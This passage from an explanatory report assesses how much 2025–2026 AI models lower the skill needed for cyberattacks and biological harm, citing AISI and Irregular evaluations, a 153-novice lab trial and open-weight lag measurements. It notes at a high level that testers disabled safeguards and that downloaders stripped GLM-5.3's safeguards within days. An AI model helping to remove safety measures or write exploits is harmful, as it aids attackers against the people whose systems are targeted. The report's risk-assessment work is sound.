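There are good reasons to say only "may". AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users would face. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services directly, when AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines first. The network had automated protection, but no security team was responding to attacks, and one of Windows' main defences was off for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that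 AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The security company Irregular also found improvement when it tested models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that model's success rate as 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, which suggests a limit to their abilities.

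AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so its results bear on skill only indirectly. The connection could be strong, because if a model can carry out an attack alone, its user needs hardly any skill beyond stating the goal. The user would still need a way into the network and a model whose safeguards don't block the attack. Open-weight models may eventually meet the second need, though in AISI's 2025 tests they trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months.

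### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview drew a lot of scepticism. Critics noted that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe followed its launch. In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit for it, two skills that the debate had treated as one.

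Epoch found a clear jump in models' ability with exploits. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 or 3 months ahead of the trend. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older benchmarks.

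The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, including users of Mythos Preview, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for this work. More searching finds more flaws, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding.

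The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had the least impressive results. They had reportedly run several AI scanners on it already, and Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no sign that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The two reports are compatible because curl may have had few flaws left to find, which would make it a poor guide to how well the model works on ordinary software.

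The jump in exploits matters more for an unskilled attacker. Anyone can look up thousands of known flaws, but turning one into a working attack takes expertise, and the firewall attacker largely failed at it. Until now, unskilled attackers have had to wait for an expert to publish the code. Cyentia's figures suggest that attacks start earlier once working code is published, so a model that writes exploits on request might have the same effect on flaws with no published exploit. Epoch expects that if these abilities became widely available, system owners would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

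The sceptics are still right that a better benchmark score does not by itself lead to an attack. A criminal must also have access to the model, trust it and find it worth the effort.

### What criminals make of it

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analyses 163 conversations about AI from 21 cybercrime forums, ranging from beginners' sites to invitation-only groups. The conversations date from January to July 2025 and involve 1,661 contributors.

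They found that forum members were increasingly curious about AI and discussed misusing ordinary AI products and building special models for crime. But members also questioned whether the tools worked, and worried about how AI would affect their businesses and their own security. The worry about security is reasonable, since AI companies can monitor their customers.

Dupont and colleagues interpret this through the sociologist Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread. A few enthusiasts try a new tool first, respected members of the community follow, and the majority wait until those members have adopted it. People adopt a tool faster when its advantage is clear, it is easy to use and try out, and they can see it working for others. By this account, criminals do not adopt AI as soon as it can help them, and they were at an early stage of adoption in the first half of 2025.

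The study covers forum discussions rather than actual attacks. These discussions may understate AI use, because people making money with it had good reason to keep quiet, or overstate it, because boasting and advertising are common on such forums. More importantly, the discussions predate the 2026 models. A criminal who decided in spring 2025 that AI was useless for serious work may well have changed their mind since.

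### Have attacks increased?

The NCSC says it has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that some of these attacks took services offline or gave attackers a foothold in a system. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. According to the NCSC, the tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. Amazon reported much the same pattern in the firewall campaign, and the NCSC's account is evidence from a separate source.

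AI-assisted attacks can increase without any rise in total attacks if criminals who were already active start using AI for their usual work. Checking whether the total has risen requires a count of all attacks over time, but IBTimes UK's account of the warning includes neither a count nor an estimate of losses. Some published figures are also unreliable. Dupont and colleagues say that experienced security professionals quickly debunked a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claiming that 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled.

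Recent incidents together make it likely that attackers now use AI routinely, but they don't reveal much about how many of those attackers could not have managed without it. In late November an attack led the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to take its online services down. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that it was "an AI-enabled attack", according to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026), but he did not describe what the AI had done. Downing Street would say only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools, which is weak evidence by itself, because conventional automated attacks are fast too. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission.

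### Finding and repairing flaws

Defenders have been using the same abilities. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43, at about $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. A year earlier the contestants had found 37%. The organisers arranged for the systems to be free for anyone to use.

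The 2026 models went further and were used on real products. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported completing a year's worth of testing in under three weeks with models such as Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview also raises fewer false alarms than earlier models because it can test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. This saves defenders a lot of time, since a person would otherwise have to investigate every report.

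Owners still have to install the patches. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, which is far faster than the patching Cyentia measured. While that gap lasts, a model that speeds up writing both patches and exploits probably helps attackers more against organisations that patch slowly, and defenders more at those that patch quickly. The victims of the firewall campaign needed stronger passwords and a second login check, so better software would not have stopped it.

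## How far have AI models lowered the skill needed for biological harm?

An AI model can attack a computer network by itself, but laboratory work still needs a person, so researchers have to measure how much AI helps by observing people do the work. In the largest trial so far, in the summer of 2025, novices with AI models were no more likely to finish a demanding sequence of tasks than novices with only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the models have improved since.

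### What written instructions leave out

People mostly learn laboratory skills by working beside someone who already has them. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* points to the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures depend on. Laboratory work also requires judgement. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes ordinary laboratory work as involving failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A beginner whose experiment fails may not know whether the problem was the materials, the timing or their own technique.

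Some of the knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons*, has studied how states and terrorists tried to make such weapons. According to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she argues that the main obstacle is acquiring the necessary knowledge, and that even people who thoroughly understand civilian biology do not easily gain weapons expertise. Much depends on how scientists share their practices and learn from each other. Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* lists both tacit knowledge and organisational problems among the things that held these programmes back.

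The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a common example. It had money, trained scientists and a clear intention to kill, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway did kill people. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) attributes the cult's frequent failures to a lack of the tacit knowledge needed to make a protocol work.

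Missing skill probably explains part of the cult's failure, but we can't tell from a single case how much was due to bad organisation instead. Members of a secretive cult can't easily ask outside experts for help, and may be afraid to report mistakes to their leaders. An AI model might make up for some of this, since a user can describe a failed experiment to it without telling a colleague.

### A trial with 153 novices

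*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, help beginners with real laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so the group was better educated in science than the average person.

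All participants first had four hours of training in using AI models. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety filters.

The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The researchers gave them goals, and they had to find their own methods and pick the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

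Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, they stand in for building a virus from its genetic code. The researchers used a relatively safe virus that cannot multiply by itself.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that the models helped or hindered participants.

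The AI group did better on most other measures. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour would occur about 6% of the time, so the result was just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 80% to 63%, which was significant. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of the group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Since the researchers looked at many outcomes, a significant result on one task is weak evidence, but the consistent lead on intermediate steps suggests that the models gave some help.

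### What the numbers allow and exclude

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If their model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true factor is between 0.74 and 2.62.

The range runs from AI cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The same analysis puts the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. So the trial does not show that AI was useless, and its effect could still matter if a very large number of people had access. But the trial makes it very unlikely that the models of mid-2025 raised the average novice's success rate fivefold or tenfold.

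The range is so wide because only nine of the 153 participants finished. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect. At the completion rate they saw, the power was only about 36% for an effect that doubled the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For an effect that tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the power was 73%.

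Experts had also expected more success. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median predicted success rates were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

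The experts clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. Their predicted success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, and there were four. The trial doesn't clearly show that they were wrong about how much AI multiplies the number of successes, because the ratio they predicted between the groups, 2.25, falls inside the interval.

The trial also differed from a real attempt, which would be harder in some ways and easier in others. Participants received a working laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Passing all three core tasks therefore did not show that someone could make a weapon. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although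 participants who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture.

### Unpractised hands or bad advice?

The details of this result don't fit very well with the idea that tacit knowledge is what protects us. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. The AI group had particular trouble with DNA assembly, which involves some planning at a computer. The models often gave wrong answers on that task, and participants could not tell that they were wrong.

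In November 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which re-examined this task using the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 29 of them began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count.

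The higher figure may be too optimistic for the group as a whole, because people who got the plan right were perhaps more careful or more able. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who got the plan wrong might have failed at the bench even with a correct plan. Whether people failed because of bad advice or poor lab skills matters for predicting the effect of newer models, since better models can fix bad advice but lab skills take practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

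Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group thought the models were less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. This could mean that the models gave bad advice, but it could also mean that some skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

### Larger gains on paper

AI helps novices much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a survey of the evidence, cites an experiment with eight sets of digital biology tasks in which novices using AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. It also reports that the leading model on a test of laboratory troubleshooting scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%.

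*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares experiments on how much AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. It lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in a controlled trial. Two earlier laboratory studies had only eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of uplift, and the other found a trend in AI's favour but had too few participants to confirm it. Across these experiments, the effect shrinks as the tasks get closer to hands-on laboratory work, though the laboratory studies were also the least able to detect an effect.

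There is no known laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest is a planning exercise in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, an AI developer, gave novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Some used its new model, Beam, and others used an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 things a workable plan should contain, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

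Reflection's exercise cannot support its conclusion that neither model offers material uplift to novices, because it compared the two models only with each other, not with a search engine. The difference between them was not statistically significant, but the sample was small and had one notable outlier, so the result is weak evidence that there is no effect. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models, but these trials are at an early stage.

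### How developers classified their models

Developers took precautions before the novices had finished their laboratory work. In July 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the new product as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level it applies to a model that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. It used the same reasoning for GPT-5 a few weeks later. Earlier that year, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would provide dangerous uplift, and released it with stricter safeguards.

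Participants in the trial used Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from August. So some of the models that the companies were treating as potentially dangerous did not make novices any more likely to finish the core sequence.

These positions are compatible because the two exercises have different burdens of proof, and thin evidence meets neither. The default assumption in a trial is that AI makes no difference unless the data are strong enough to show otherwise, whereas a precautionary classification treats the model as possibly dangerous unless tests rule that out.

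The starting points differ because the consequences of being wrong differ. Suppose the burden of safeguards on a company and its users is one-hundredth of the harm that the safeguards would be expected to prevent if the model were dangerous. They would then be worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A trial that cannot rule out a doubling of success rates can hardly push that chance below 1%. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), also argues that safeguards take months to build, so companies should have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed. Besides, Hong and colleagues published their results half a year after the trial ended, by which time newer models were out.

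Precaution also has drawbacks. METR notes that filters for dangerous questions also block some legitimate ones from scientists. OpenAI's "High" classification is a precaution rather than a finding, so anyone who cites it as proof that AI can help a beginner make a biological weapon is claiming more than OpenAI did.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two capability levels, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In July it said that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The distinction matters because users with only basic training are a concern for known weapons, while a novel weapon would probably require a skilled and well-funded team even with AI.

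The second judgement is becoming harder to make. In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 was also below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The trial with novices provides little evidence about that risk, since none of its participants resembled such attackers.

### The argument among biosecurity researchers

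In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue that people take too much reassurance from the need for tacit knowledge. They say the term covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. A beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter a synthetic biology competition every year.

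Unlike those students, the novices in the trial had no teachers. Even with a laboratory and supplies, fewer than 7% of the novices who had only the internet for guidance completed the core sequence in eight weeks. Jia and colleagues seem to be right about individual skills such as cell culture, but the trial gives less support to the idea that a beginner can quickly combine several of them alone.

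Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create. The trial fits this argument quite well, because participants had to know what to ask a model and how to recognise a wrong answer. But this expertise may become less necessary as models improve, and 2026 models that handle poorly worded questions better are an early sign of this.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI model can replace the mentor a beginner lacks. Klempner points out that readers cannot learn from a manual why their experiment failed, but may be able to find out from a frontier model. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, goes further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, part of which is headed "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". One of his examples is a set of AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria and that worked in the laboratory.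 This impressive result shows what AI can do for trained scientists, but it is little evidence of what AI can do for beginners. A middle position, set out in an article from the University of Cambridge, is that the risks from AI may not be transformative, but AI could gradually weaken the tacit-knowledge barrier, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

People with some training may be a bigger concern than complete novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university biology could gain more from AI because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. There are far fewer of them, but they are already closer to being able to do harm. In the trial, prior experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped with cell culture, but nearly all the participants had so little experience that the comparison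 was unlikely to show one. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, proposes extending the method to more skilled groups, such as PhD students, in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

The trial changed some forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk, but not by much. Parry and colleagues asked them for the chance that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. If 25% of that group completed it, and only 5% of those using the internet alone, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise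 to 0.7%.

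## How soon does a capability held by one company reach everyone?

A company that builds the first model with a dangerous ability can choose who uses it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it doesn't control how long other developers take to build something similar or whether they publish the weights. By most tests of computer attacks in 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best *closed* models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls.

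### Cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread of AI capabilities with a simple formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts training spending into a number of computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same money buys more performance every year.

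This has two consequences. The *access effect* is that any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that any fixed budget buys a higher level of performance, which helps every developer, including the richest. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first none of them can train a model with a particular capability. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches it first, then the mid-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has reached further capabilities that the other two can't. So large developers usually encounter new capabilities first, whether useful or dangerous.

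Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. At these rates, the cost of achieving the same result falls about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. This roughly matches one of their examples, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

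The leading developers' budgets have grown, which has helped them stay ahead. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. But the biggest spender does not always reach a capability first. AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3. A dangerous capability in biology could therefore first appear in a small specialised model, and anyone monitoring only the largest developers would miss it.

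For misuse, the access effect matters more than the leaders' advantage, because an exploit that works against a hospital's computers still works even if a richer company has a better model.

### When the first developer doesn't notice

Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, developers may overlook some of their models' dangerous capabilities, which are then discovered only after wide release. Meanwhile, the developers behind the leader keep catching up, whether or not the leader knows what its own model can do.

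Suppose that followers need four months to reproduce a capability and publish it. A developer that finds it on the first day has four months to warn people and help them repair their systems. If the developer instead releases the model immediately and outsiders discover the capability two months later, only two months remain, and any customer could have used the capability since the first day. If the developer published the weights before finding the capability, there is no lag, because followers do not need to reproduce it.

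Companies that follow may not notice a dangerous capability either, because a developer trying to match a rival's programming scores has little reason to look for one the rival never reported. The capability can then spread through several releases without any developer having decided to accept the risk.

### Why months instead of years?

The falling cost of training cannot by itself explain a lag of only a few months. If the cost falls 3.6-fold a year, it drops by only about a third in four months, and a model that cost $100 million to train would still cost about $600,000 four years later. This rate comes from image recognition, and progress in language models may be faster. Still, a developer four months behind the leader is probably either spending nearly as much as the leader did or benefiting from the leader's work.

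Other developers now learn less from published methods than they once did. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but gave almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that algorithmic advances now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change companies. A rival company, a state or a major terrorist group might also steal a model's weights.

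Another route is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Sources disagree about how much capability this transfers. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that unauthorised copies only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing the cybersecurity abilities of GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so keeping a model from the public makes it harder to copy this way.

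A capability reaches the public fastest when a well-funded developer publishes its model's weights. The individual in Pilz and colleagues' example, instead of waiting years for training to become cheap enough, gets the capability on the same day as everyone else. The Kalashnikov spread in a similar way, because a government that could afford to make rifles gave them away. So how long most people wait depends on how far the best developer willing to publish its weights lags behind the leader.

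That developer may not need a new large training run to catch up. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released two months earlier, and changed only the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on one test of exploit-writing, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to the business news site KrASIA. Z.ai called these abilities "emergent" and said it had not trained GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

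### Measured lags

Testers measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases. AISI did this in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is about four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 in the same weeks as AISI, and their results show how much the lag depends on the test, even for one model.

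| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, all capabilities | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

AISI's short tasks are better evidence than its simulated networks, because there are 70 tasks and only a few networks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that a failure on a network can be hard to interpret, because the model may lack skill at attacking computers or may just lose track of a long plan. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tune them for the tests. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro,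 did worse than both GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated company network, so the seven-month figure applies only to the best open-weight model.

Other tests show open-weight models catching up first on short, well-defined tasks. Lawfare reported that an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, which came out in late January 2026, found it competitive with the leading closed models on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested a later version, Kimi K3, on ExploitBench. This Carnegie Mellon University benchmark uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code, and gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% for Kimi K3, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never managed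 to run code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Kimi K3 finished AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, in April, so by this measure open-weight models were only three months behind. However, the most capable closed models tested by then finished it in six or seven of ten attempts, and no open-weight model came close. The lag before open-weight models first succeed at a task can be much shorter than the lag before they succeed reliably, and a criminal without the skill to fix a failed attack would probably need a model that succeeds reliably.

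Not everyone accepts a figure as low as four months. In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The report also mentions the argument that better benchmark scores do not show that Chinese companies have overcome their shortage of computing power. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, suggested that Chinese companies may have very good models they haven't released. Sacks and Stamos were discussing a contest between countries, but the public gets a capability only when somebody releases it or it leaks. Until then, a Chinese model adds nothing to what an ordinary criminal can do.

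### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, anyone could download a model that did about as well on one demanding test, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai launched it on 14 August, at first for selected partners, and held back the weights for two weeks for safety testing. Baptista and Chen quote a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

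When Anthropic ran the ExploitBench test, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The benchmark has 41 flaws, so each model probably had ten attempts at each.

Chance could easily explain the difference between 12.2% and 13.7%. If both models had the same true success rate, two sets of 410 attempts would differ by six or more successes over half the time. But the true rates may still differ. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from a six-point advantage for Mythos Preview to a three-point advantage for GLM-5.3, and six points is a large gap when success rates are around 13%. The interval should probably be wider, because repeated attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together and so provide less information than attempts on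 410 different flaws.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, depends on closed models for its business, and used the results to argue for independent government testing of capable models. These are reasons to want its numbers checked, although a company gains little commercially by announcing that a free model nearly matches one of its own most restricted products. CAISI provides a partial check. In September it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic said this broadly matched its own findings.

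When GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in August, Anthropic had already built a stronger model, Mythos 5. Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports ExploitBench scores, with partial credit, of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. On a second benchmark with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The two scored about the same at finding flaws, with 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 may have caught up on this skill, or the test may have become too easy to separate strong models, as Epoch AI found with the benchmarks that first compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5.

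Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. In one experiment, a researcher gave the smaller model public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40. In another, the full model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them over a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The experiments suggest that these models can save an expert a lot of time. They are weaker evidence that the models would help beginners, because the person guiding the model knew what to ask for and could judge the result.

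The two models differ mainly in who can use them and under what conditions. CAISI's four-month estimate compares GLM-5.3 with American systems, some of which are available only to vetted users. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests. But people who download a model can weaken its safeguards, and developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

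### Tests by outside companies

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October on 13 simulated attacks, each with many steps that depend on one another. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, a Swedish news report, says that in August Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete any, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12 in a separate evaluation. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten. The scenarios differed, so these numbers don't give an exact ratio, but the gap between GLM-5.3 and both Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra is too large to dismiss.

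Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If that is the right comparison, the open-weight models of July and August 2026 were seven or eight months behind closed models on long attacks, which is close to AISI's figure for simulated networks.

By contrast, in a test that the Israeli company A Security published on 23 November 2026, two open-weight models matched or beat all five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws in web applications, Infosecurity Magazine reports. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. A Security created the applications for this test, so no model could have seen the answers in training.

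This is good evidence that open-weight models can compete on one kind of task, but it does not show that they have reached the frontier. Each simulated environment contained only 14 flaws, so the difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw. The test included no Anthropic models. A Security also ran every model inside its own system of four AI agents and gave them all the same 100 leads to follow, which left the models with less of the planning that makes Irregular's scenarios hard.

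The models' costs varied more than their scores. A Security calculated that each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and between $9.54 and $31.85 with the closed models. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, so open weights do not guarantee a low price. The company's figures leave out several parts of a full scan, including the search for leads, and use official prices for GLM-5.3 but recorded spending for the other models. Still, DeepSeek cost about a twelfth as much as the cheapest closed model, which probably reflects a real difference. Low prices matter to attackers who rely on volume, as the firewall attacker did.

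Open-weight models have also proved useful on real systems. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find vulnerabilities in live networks, including those of banks, airlines and government agencies. Tenzai's staff are professionals, so the result is better evidence of what experts can do with the models than of what amateurs could do.

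### What a lag in months leaves out

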